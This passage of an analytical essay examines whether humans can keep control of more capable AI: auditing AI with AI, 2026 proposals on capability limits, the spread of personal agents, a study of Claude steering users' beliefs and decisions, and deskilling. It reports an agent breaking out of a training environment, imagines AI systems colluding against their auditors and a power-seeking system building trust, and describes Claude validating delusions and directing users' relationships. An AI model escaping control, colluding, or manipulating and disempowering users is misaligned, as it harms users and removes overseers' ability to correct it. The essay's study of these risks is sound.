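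It is less clear that any real AI would put people in this position. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" once it is large enough to stop the usual checks from working, so they fail almost by definition when the gap is radical. A related objection is that nothing beyond human understanding could ever pass tests taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results. Central banks largely pass the accountability test, for example, while COMPAS partly fails the legitimacy test. That is a fair defence of the tests, but it doesn't establish how capable an AI would have to be before people could no longer judge it.

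Humans' ability to keep control of more capable AI probably varies from task to task, because AI's abilities are uneven and because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A mathematician may follow every line of a proof after failing for years to discover it. Similarly, an AI could arrive at a policy by reasoning that no human can follow, and then defend it with reasons that humans can assess. The case for the policy would be harder to assess if it rested on a forecast that combined millions of details.

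People can also judge a government by its results, and they can notice empty shelves without knowing any economics. Rost considers this the best case for AI government, but doubts that people would know what to measure. A health service can meet every waiting-time target while its care gets worse in ways the targets don't measure, and a superintelligence might be the only one able to tell. It could also influence the figures people use to judge it.

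Rost therefore suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can assess outcomes. It could then work on preventing power cuts, but not decide how much risk to take with the climate over the next two centuries, since nobody who approved the policy would live to see how it turned out.

### Guardians who really are wiser

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued against "guardianship", the idea that people with superior knowledge should rule, which goes back to Plato's philosopher-kings. According to Rost, Dahl thought that in practice no one could be knowledgeable and virtuous enough to be a guardian, and that no identifiable group had ever shown the necessary competence. Central bankers are not guardians, because legislatures can take their power back.

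A superintelligence might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human could have, but not necessarily the virtue. A system that understood people perfectly could use that understanding to help them or to manipulate them.

Even if the system had both, people would have to recognise this before putting it in charge. A long record of good advice would help them judge, as it does with surgeons, but a system that was only seeking power would also have good reason to build such a record.

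If people could reliably identify guardians who were wise and good, Dahl's doubts about competence would no longer apply. Anyone who still objected would need a different argument, such as Estlund's point that knowing best doesn't make someone the boss. Rost agrees that the case against guardianship would then have to rest on objections like Estlund's. So someone who opposes AI guardians only because human rulers have always been fallible should be willing to change their mind.

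### Using one AI to check another

Legislators already rely on economists to help them question central bankers, so they might rely on one AI to question another. Suppose, in the earlier example, that an AI auditor detects four in five of the bad decisions that are too complicated for humans. The share of bad decisions that gets past every check then falls from 31% to about 6%. But the auditor may have the same flaws as the system it audits, especially if one company built both. If shared flaws make it miss half of the complicated bad decisions, and it detects four in five of the rest, about 18% of all bad decisions get past every check.

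People would now depend on the auditor, whose reports they might not be able to evaluate either. A second auditor would raise the same problem. Even so, people are usually safer relying on two rivals than on one expert. Jurors who know no chemistry can often reach a sensible verdict after hearing expert witnesses attack each other's evidence. This could work with AI if the two systems gained more from exposing each other than from cooperating, and if people found out often enough which had been right. People would also need to be able to replace either system.

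Chin and colleagues define control as setting goals and reliably achieving them. By that definition, rivalry among AI systems could restore a good deal of human control. Republican theorists, who are concerned with domination, would be less satisfied, because people would be at the systems' mercy if the systems could come to an agreement among themselves, even if they never had. Rost thinks that any workable arrangement would probably need several systems checking one another, and that this might change the conclusion about domination, but does not analyse the case in detail.

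The power to dismiss may be the hardest to preserve. Rost says there is no equivalent to replacing a central bank's leaders when the agent isn't a person. That seems too strong, since a government could switch to a competing system or go back to an earlier version. But a country that had let AI run its electricity grid for thirty years might have nobody left who could run it without AI. Some systems might also be impossible to switch off. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) describes a memo by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who foresees "sovereign agents" with no human owner and no single location where someone could shut them down.

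### What leaders promised in late 2026

On 30 November 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies and the British prime minister set out plans for keeping AI under control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

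Their plan would limit the gap in ability itself, which Rost blames for the failure of the checks. Their reasoning is also similar to Rost's. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't specify where to set it, who would check that companies complied or what would happen if one didn't. A parliament would similarly have very little control over its central bank if it told the bank to keep inflation low but set no target and had no way to replace the governor.

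Even if OpenAI keeps its promise, humans could lose control to a system that another company built. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. Altman and Brockman now want every leading company to make the same commitment. They add that in September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models when an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment, and that the company lost ground to its competitors as a result.

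Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he calls for agreement on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
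- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

Burnham hopes to include these in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. They cover monitoring and outside experts, two of the methods people use to control surgeons and central bankers. But "always" is a high standard. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute had told Burnham a day earlier that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Governments that took the principle literally would have to keep AI out of any role in which people might be unable to stop it, however well it did the job.

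Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, offers a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but wants to slow it down by law. As Parekh (2026) explains in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, leading companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government or licensed testers could block training as well as release. Evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors do in banks. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and could not go ahead with models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

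The power to block training would give outsiders something close to the power to dismiss. The comparison with bank supervisors is less reassuring because, as Rost recalls, fragmented supervision was one of the failures behind the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Those supervisors were also dealing with bankers whose minds were much like their own, while evaluators may need one AI's help to understand another.

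Anthropic has begun to apply parts of the plan to itself, but it will wait only 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports some of Amodei's proposals but complains that he asserts without argument that careful work by developers can make the risks very small.

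Amodei's case for slowing down is mainly about safety. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that risk prevention needed time to keep up with AI's growing abilities. Someone who cared only about safety would not object to AI rule that was certain to be safe. Altman and Brockman also want to preserve individual agency and freedom, and Burnham says that elected governments must shape AI's future. These reasons could count against AI rule even if everyone's welfare were permanently guaranteed, but none of the three explains why they would matter in that case.

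They also don't fully settle which humans should be in control. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's own company is winning the race he wants to slow. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they don't say how society would decide. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* describes an interview in which Altman worries that fear of AI escaping human control could help a few companies or people take control of it.

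## How everyday use of AI shifts who makes decisions

Altman, Amodei and Burnham want to stop AI from taking control that people would rather keep. But people also choose to hand decisions to AI, often for ordinary reasons, such as avoiding an hour on the phone to an internet provider. Rules about how companies train powerful models would do little to prevent this, because the AI is doing what its users asked and they are usually pleased with it.

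### From asking a question to no longer checking

If a household's internet bill goes up, an AI system could help in five ways, each leaving the household with less to decide.

| Step | What the AI does | What the household does |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for information | Lists other providers and their prices | Compares them and chooses |
| Taking advice | Recommends one provider | Weighs the recommendation |
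| Accepting a default | Fills in an order with that provider | Agrees or objects |
| Delegating the act | Switches provider and reports back | Sets the goal and reads the report |
| No longer reviewing | Switches whenever it finds a better deal | Pays the bill |

Even at the first step the AI has some influence, since a provider it leaves off the list is unlikely to get the contract. At the third step, the household goes from needing a reason to pick a provider to needing a reason to object, so people who don't much care will tap "yes". By the last step, the household may not know there was a decision to make.

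Defaults can affect opinions as well as purchases. *Who's in Charge?* cites a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues, who found that writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions people expressed in their texts.

People can have a good reason to stop checking what an AI agent does. Suppose it takes a minute to check a purchase, the user values that minute at 30 cents, and a mistake costs $20 on average. If checking always catches mistakes, it is worthwhile only when the chance of one is above 1.5%, because 1.5% of $20 is 30 cents. A sensible person would check every purchase by an agent that gets 5% of them wrong, and none by an agent that gets 1% wrong. So as agents improve, even careful people will supervise them less. The calculation leaves out problems that people would notice only by looking regularly, such as an agent gradually switching to more expensive brands.

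### The personal agents of 2026

In September 2026, Meta and OpenAI each launched personal agents that act as well as advise. Meta's Muse can read its user's email, book travel, negotiate and pay by card, and it keeps working after the user closes the app (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*). OpenAI's Dots arrange meetings and trips, manage budgets and write software. Sam Altman told developers that they could delegate work to a Dot as they would to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff" (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*).

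Both agents also make suggestions nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says Dots will "find ways to help before you ask". In one of its examples, a Dot notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves.

Few people would object to that. But this kind of agent can skip the first two steps and start with a proposal that needs only a "yes". A promotional picture for Muse includes the message "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?" Many parents would be grateful, but others might have enjoyed making the costumes with their children if the offer hadn't arrived before they had thought about it.

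For now, both agents normally get the user's approval before they spend money. Muse works through a separate system that lets low-risk tasks go ahead but requires the user's permission for anything consequential. Dots pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which requires a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The user reviews the items and the total, then approves the purchase, for example with a fingerprint.

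OpenAI does not expect this to last. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thinks users will eventually hand purchases over entirely, within limits they set on spending, categories or time periods. Their role would then be similar to that of a legislature that sets a central bank's mandate, although they could change their minds much more quickly. Dots are also gaining access to more of their users' lives. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that since 2 December they have been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords.

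The settings for apps that people connect to ChatGPT, such as email, already let them give up review in stages. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels:

- ChatGPT always asks.
- It can read without asking, but asks before changing anything.
- It can also take low-risk actions without asking.
- It can take any supported action without asking.

Some requests for approval include an "Always allow" button, so people can give up future reviews just when reviewing is most tiresome. OpenAI warns that the widest permission carries elevated risk and doesn't offer it as a standard setting for a whole account.

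OpenAI may require more review when an action could affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. These are sensible criteria for preventing damage, but they don't measure how much a choice matters to someone. Dots can watch property websites for apartments that fit their owner's budget and preferences. Reading listings leaves nothing to undo, but the apartments Dots show their owner may determine where that person lives for the next ten years.

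Other companies can slow the change. Amazon stops agents like these from buying on its platform, and United Airlines said in November that it would block them from booking tickets.

### What shoppers are willing to hand over

Consumers seem less enthusiastic than the companies. Only 31% of people surveyed by *Vogue Business* said they would outsource their shopping to an AI agent, even one that understood their taste and knew what they had bought before. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that respondents were more open to an AI assistant than to an AI buyer. Some feared losing control of their spending if purchases became too automatic.

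This is limited evidence about which decisions people want to keep. Most respondents had never bought clothes or cosmetics with AI's help, so many were rejecting something they hadn't tried. Many people also enjoy choosing clothes, unlike renewing car insurance. The survey was about shopping, so it doesn't show whether the same people would insist on a human judge or surgeon.

Some of the reluctance is probably about fraud rather than who decides. In the same survey, 72% said they would not share their card details. ChatGPT Wallet gives the shop a substitute card number, so neither the shop nor the agent gets the real one. A shopper whose only objection was fraud might now let the agent buy, but would have no more say than before over what it bought.

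### Which decisions people bring to a chatbot

People already ask AI to settle personal matters. In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors, one of them a colleague at Anthropic, published *Who's in Charge?*, the first large study of how often this might do harm. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. Unlike the kinds of disempowerment that Bales describes, this can happen to someone who keeps every ability and every vote.

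In the paper's example, a resident is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince the resident that the forest is only scrubland, which would be *reality distortion*. It might pressure the resident into thinking that economic needs come before nature, which would be *value judgement distortion*. Or the resident, short of time, might ask it to write a comment for the public consultation and submit one that misstates their position, which would be *action distortion*.

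Researchers can't read a person's real values from a transcript, so the study mainly measures the potential for these distortions. One AI model filtered out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated this potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". A conversation counted as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, the user trusted only Claude's ethical guidance, or the user left many decisions in different areas of life to Claude.

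Anthropic's summary of the study gives the rates below. The last column applies the severe rates to a hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a day.

| Potential for | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases per 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | about 1 in 245 | about 1 in 1,300 | about 7,700 |
| Value judgement distortion | about 1 in 210 | about 1 in 2,100 | about 4,800 |
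| Action distortion | about 1 in 113 | about 1 in 6,000 | about 1,700 |

Action distortion has the lowest severe rate but the highest moderate rate. Very few people seem to let Claude run their lives, but many more ask it what to do about something important. Moderate action distortion would occur in almost 90,000 of every 10 million conversations.

The risk is concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The rate was about 5% each for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations.

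In some of the conversations about romance, Claude wrote message after message for the user to send, including emojis, and told the user to wait three or four hours before replying. In others, it called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. When people's beliefs were at risk, Claude usually endorsed what they already suspected and rarely made things up.

People asked for nearly all of this. They wanted to know what to say or whether they were in the wrong, and they rarely argued with the answer. Anthropic concludes that users gave up their judgement voluntarily, and that Claude went along when it could have turned the question back to them.

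Some people had apparently acted on what Claude told them. The researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of distorted action in 0.018%. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted a false belief kept believing it. The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, but they could detect one only if the user recognised the distortion within the same conversation.

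### Why approval is a poor safeguard

Companies would have a commercial reason to stop their AI from steering people if people disliked it, so the researchers looked at conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

User approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's words or moral verdicts, probably because those signs often included regret. Approval stayed above average among users who had come to believe something false. A company may therefore eventually learn about bad advice from user ratings, but those ratings are least likely to reveal the users who have been misled most thoroughly.

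This matters because developers use human ratings to train AI. *Who's in Charge?* also tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which an AI might take over a user's judgement, and kept the 360 most likely to have that effect. They then generated up to 32 answers to each and used the preference model to pick the best. Its choices were about as disempowering as answers picked without it. Training of this kind would apparently neither remove the problem nor make it much worse.

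The problem may be growing. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for it rose, most sharply around June 2025. The growing share of conversations about personal topics can't fully explain this, because the rate also rose within those topics.

Anthropic had released two new models shortly before the sharp rise, but the releases alone wouldn't explain an increase that took several months. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The rise could also be partly an artifact of the sample, because people may have sent fewer ratings about basic errors as the models made fewer of them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share.

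### How far to trust the rates

The study covers only Claude, whose users may differ from those of ChatGPT or a companion app. Because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, they couldn't tell whether a user who asked for a break-up message sent it, or how often that user asked for similar messages. The rates are also per conversation, so the 7,700 severe cases could involve far fewer than 7,700 people.

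Rare events are also hard to count accurately. In more than 95% of test cases, the AI's rating was within one level of a human's, but that measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing. If the AI wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, 5,000 of the 7,700 would be false alarms. The first filter makes the opposite error, since it discarded more than 10% of the conversations it should have kept. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

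The study also doesn't show what people would have done without Claude. Someone who wants to hear that their partner is a narcissist can usually find a friend who will agree. To learn whether AI makes people's judgement worse, researchers would need to compare people who use it with similar people who sought advice elsewhere. *Who's in Charge?* cites two randomised trials of sustained AI use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to people's psychological health or well-being.

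### Losing a skill and losing control

Sailors who rely on GPS may forget how to navigate by the stars. Sharma and colleagues use this example to argue that people can lose a skill without being disempowered. The sailors still choose where to go, and they get there more reliably than before. On this view, losing a skill is disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values.

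The reverse can also happen. The resident who submits a misleading comment about the forest still knows how to write a comment, but this one doesn't express the resident's view.

However, sailors who can't use a sextant are in trouble if the satellites fail or whoever runs them switches off the signal. Skills that people no longer need every day can still help them do without a system or notice when it is wrong. For example, a doctor who can't spot a growth unaided is badly placed to tell whether the AI has missed one.

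Some of the few direct measurements of this come from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen as they work. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared the colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it with those they performed without AI in the three months after.

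Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided procedures. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. If AI caused the whole difference, the doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per thousand unaided procedures.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skills in this way. It also points out that nobody assigned the procedures at random. The patients might have differed between the two periods, or detection might have been falling anyway. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

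A newer trial in Norway did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which is slightly different from the measure used in the Polish study.

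| Procedures with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Afterwards they seemed to keep more than half of this gain, but their patients in the last phase were older and more often had symptoms. Once the researchers adjusted for such differences, the doctors were performing about as well as they had at the start. The trial therefore found no measurable sign of the lasting improvement the researchers had expected, or of a loss of skill.

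The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after they gave up AI were 0.93 times what they had been before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's adjusted figure for adenomas was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The intervals overlap, so both studies are compatible with a modest loss of skill. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

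In both studies, doctors still decided what to remove and whether to switch the AI on. But if the Polish finding is right, a hospital that stopped using AI would have worse results for some time, so it might keep a system it was unhappy with.

### Whether voluntary deference is a loss

*Who's in Charge?* recognizes that deferring to someone isn't always a loss. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to accept another person's authority. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness. This control could disempower the patient, but it does so only if the doctor departs from what the patient sees as their own interest.

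Chin and colleagues define control as setting goals and reliably achieving them. By that definition, handing a task to an AI can give people more control. An agent might help someone who finds official forms impossible to finally receive the benefits they are owed. A person caring for a sick parent might prefer to spend the afternoon with them while an AI compares insurance policies.

A republican would ask whether people can take the decision back. Someone who can dismiss an agent at any moment is in a much better position than a slave with a kind master, and most users can currently dismiss their AI. But leaving gets harder as people come to depend on it. About 1 in 2,500 conversations in the study showed severe reliance on Claude. Some of these users asked it whether to shower or eat first. They were free to stop, but became distressed when they thought they might run out of messages.

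People may also agree to every step without agreeing to the result. A man might let an AI correct his emails, then draft replies to his colleagues, and then to his brother. He might approve each change because it saves him time, but be dismayed to realize that he hasn't written to his brother in his own words for two years. The members of a society could similarly hand over a great many decisions to AI without ever voting to do so.

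The strongest disagreement is about people who defer to AI and never regret it. Sharma and colleagues say they chose their three kinds of distortion because each can lead people to do things they later regret. If regret is what makes deference bad, better AI could remove the problem, since few people would regret sending a message that saved their marriage, even if an AI wrote it.

But the researchers also believe that each person must discover their own values. They think an AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering the user, even if its intentions are good. On that view, users can be disempowered even when they are content.

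Suppose an AI's personal advice always makes people happier. A woman asks it whether to leave her husband, and it tells her to stay. She does, without working out what she thinks, and they are happy together for thirty years. Anyone who values decisions only for their effect on welfare would say she has lost nothing, but others would feel that she never really chose her marriage, even though it is a good one.

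Hardly anyone would feel the same about their internet provider. If making one's own decisions is valuable for its own sake, that value is probably much greater in choices that express what a person cares about than in chores. Dots and Muse mostly offer to take over chores, while the conversations that worried the researchers were mostly about love, health and how to live.

People have always taken such questions to priests, parents and fortune-tellers, but those advisers disagreed with one another, and each reached a limited number of people. A popular AI model advises millions. If a million people asked it whether to leave their partners, and a slight bias changed its answer for one in a hundred, the bias would push 10,000 people in the same direction. None of them could detect it from their own conversation.

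The age at which a person starts deferring to AI also matters. A sixty-year-old who asks an AI about a family quarrel can compare its answer with opinions about families formed over decades. A child who takes every quarrel to an AI from the age of eight may never form opinions of their own to compare with its advice. That child might grow up agreeing with everything the AI recommends, and it would be hard to tell whether the AI had learned the child's values or taught the child those values.

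## What happens to people when machines surpass them

AI can surpass people at something without making any decisions for them. This happened to chess players in the 1990s, to Go players in 2016 and to many mathematicians in 2026. If being outperformed is a harm in itself, there should be signs of it in their lives.

A village baker may be proud of making the best bread in the district, glad that her neighbours depend on her for fresh bread, and happy simply to make a good loaf. If a factory starts delivering better bread, she is no longer the best, and if it delivers enough for everyone, her neighbours no longer need hers. She can still bake well, though she may need another source of income to pay for ingredients.

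### Chess after Deep Blue

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik. For many years no human has had a realistic chance against the best programs.

People didn't lose interest in chess after machines mastered it. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Many of those accounts are idle, and the pandemic, a popular television drama and live streaming explain much of the growth, so computers may have had little to do with it.

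Chess still has professional players. When Gukesh Dommaraju won the world championship in 2024, aged 18, the prize fund was $2.5 million. Programs play far better than humans, but few people watch them play each other. Spectators at human games often see a program's running estimate of who is winning, so an amateur may know that the champion has blundered before the champion does.

Computers have made some parts of professional chess less pleasant. Players use programs to prepare their openings and memorise long sequences of moves. Magnus Carlsen, who gave up the world title in 2023 because he lacked the motivation to defend it, has promoted a version of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, which makes this preparation much less useful. Organisers also have to search players for hidden devices. These problems would not exist if the programs were just as strong but nobody could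 consult them.

Machines now play chess better than the world champion, but this seems to bother chess players very little. Nobody ever relied on their games to meet a practical need, so being surpassed did not make the players much less needed.

### Lee Sedol and the players who stayed

The South Korean Go player Lee Sedol had won 18 international titles when AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat him 4–1 in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also been in dispute with the Korean professionals' association, so AI may not have been his only reason. But in 2024 he told The New York Times that he could no longer enjoy the game after losing to AI.

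Lee had thought of Go as something like an art, in which players expressed themselves through their moves. There is less room for that when anyone can use a program to find the best move. Losing first place also spoiled his pleasure in playing well, even though he could still play.

Other players reacted differently to similar experiences. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017 and kept competing. Shin Jin-seo, who later came to dominate Go, plays so much like a program that Korean fans gave him a nickname that puns on the Korean for "artificial intelligence".

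Professional Go players also got better. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each one, a superhuman Go program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. If these chances were 51% and 54%, for example, the player's move was three percentage points worse than the program's. The comparison involved 58 billion simulated game patterns.

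The quality of professional players' decisions changed little for decades, then rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made moves that nobody had tried before more often, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

The study has no comparison group of professionals who never encountered the programs. It also uses a program to grade players who had learned from programs, so anyone who memorised the openings programs play most often would score well. In a separate study of about 750,000 professional moves, Choi and colleagues found the greatest improvement early in the game, when memorised moves are most useful. Still, copying a program that beats everyone is a good way to win, and the players did get stronger. Neither study measured whether players enjoyed Go more or less, and some, like Lee, had stopped loving it.

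### What an achievement requires

In *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2021), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm describe a different loss, the loss of achievement. On their account, you achieve something when you bring about a valuable result through your own competent and voluntary effort. You achieve something by restoring a ruined vineyard, for example, but not by inheriting one. They consider an achievement greater when the result is more valuable, requires more sacrifice from you, or depends more on what you did.

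Automation can make people's work less of an achievement without making the results worse. Suppose a doctor who used to work out rare diagnoses now approves the ones a program suggests. The patients may do better, but the doctor has contributed much less to their recovery. Danaher and Nyholm call it an "achievement gap" when something good happens and nobody deserves the credit. It is the reverse of the "responsibility gap" that philosophers worry about, where nobody deserves the blame for harm done by a machine.

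According to *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024), Danaher and Nyholm think fully automating a task will almost certainly reduce the achievement people find in it. If AI does only part of the task, the loss depends on what the worker still contributes and how much autonomy they have.

Chess has no such gap, because the rules forbid help and a player who beats a grandmaster has done it alone. The effect is harder to judge when someone chooses to work without AI. A mathematician might spend two years proving a theorem that a program could have proved in an afternoon. The work takes as much skill and effort as ever, but the result is worth less to everyone else, so on Danaher and Nyholm's account the achievement is smaller. The philosopher Gwen Bradford thinks that difficulty can make an achievement valuable even if what it produces is worthless.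 That would explain why people admire someone who climbs a mountain that has a cable car, and it would mean that the mathematician's achievement keeps most of its value.

### Mathematicians in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and in October it released 372 more results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problem, are different. Theorists had long regarded proving this as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem.

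In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in September that he didn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. If he proved one, it would be for enjoyment or edification. He also no longer knew what to tell his graduate students about their careers.

One of the October results was a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Aaronson reports on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, that their nine-year-old son told her she had been "cooked". The messages she sent that night were mostly about the mathematics. She found the paper impossible to read without AI, and still suspected there was a proof using more natural ideas. She also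 imagined a future that would be "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out.

In November, three other researchers published a fast algorithm for connecting all the points in a network with the smallest total length of links, a problem Moshkovitz had spent about two years on. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes their statement that AI had generated the main ideas. The researchers checked and simplified the result, which was an achievement, but not what people usually mean by solving a famous problem.

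Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on computer-checked proofs, collected other reactions in *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. A colleague who studies fluids called the Navier–Stokes news "extremely depressing". A postdoctoral researcher was thinking of leaving mathematics. A doctoral student who had been stuck on a lemma, a small step in a larger proof, wondered what the point of it all was after ChatGPT proved the lemma at the first attempt. Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, refuses to use AI at all.

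Buzzard himself wakes up every morning excited about the future of his field, even though AI has overtaken some of his own work. A month earlier, he had written a post entitled "FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it", about Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof he had been trying to put into computer-checkable form.

Younger mathematicians may have more to fear than professors with secure jobs and a list of theorems, who can more easily be excited. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) expects the subject to thrive, but notes that "everyone is anxious" and that students and early-career researchers especially don't know what to do. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes how students, postdocs and professors at Berkeley were angry and frustrated when Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, told them their profession might not exist when the students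 graduated. These accounts come from people who chose to write or speak up, so we can't infer from them how most mathematicians feel.

### Whether they minded losing first place

Hardly any of these people had ever been the best at what they did. The doctoral student presumably knew several mathematicians who could have proved the lemma faster, but they were busy with other problems, so the student still had something to contribute. People can live happily alongside others who are far more talented, as long as those others can't do everything. AI can work on many problems at once, often cheaply. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes a test of four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems. For seven of the problems, at least one system gave an acceptable solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. So the student has probably lost the sense of being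 needed, which doesn't require being the best.

Some of the sadness is about losing a familiar open problem, which would also have happened if a human, rather than AI, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Yates compares the proof to waking up and finding that a mountain you have always seen from your window has gone. The news doesn't seem to have put people off the mathematics. When Jack Thorne gave a talk on the proof in Cambridge, the audience was almost too big for the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

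Lance Fortnow, who has spent much of his career on computational complexity, seems to care more about the answers than about who finds them. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, he discusses P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. He believes that the answer is no and that he won't live to see a proof "by man or machine". He likens language models working on the problem to cavemen cooperating to reach the moon. Yet he would be happy to be wrong, and would most like someone to find a practical algorithm showing that the answer is yes, because it could help cure diseases.

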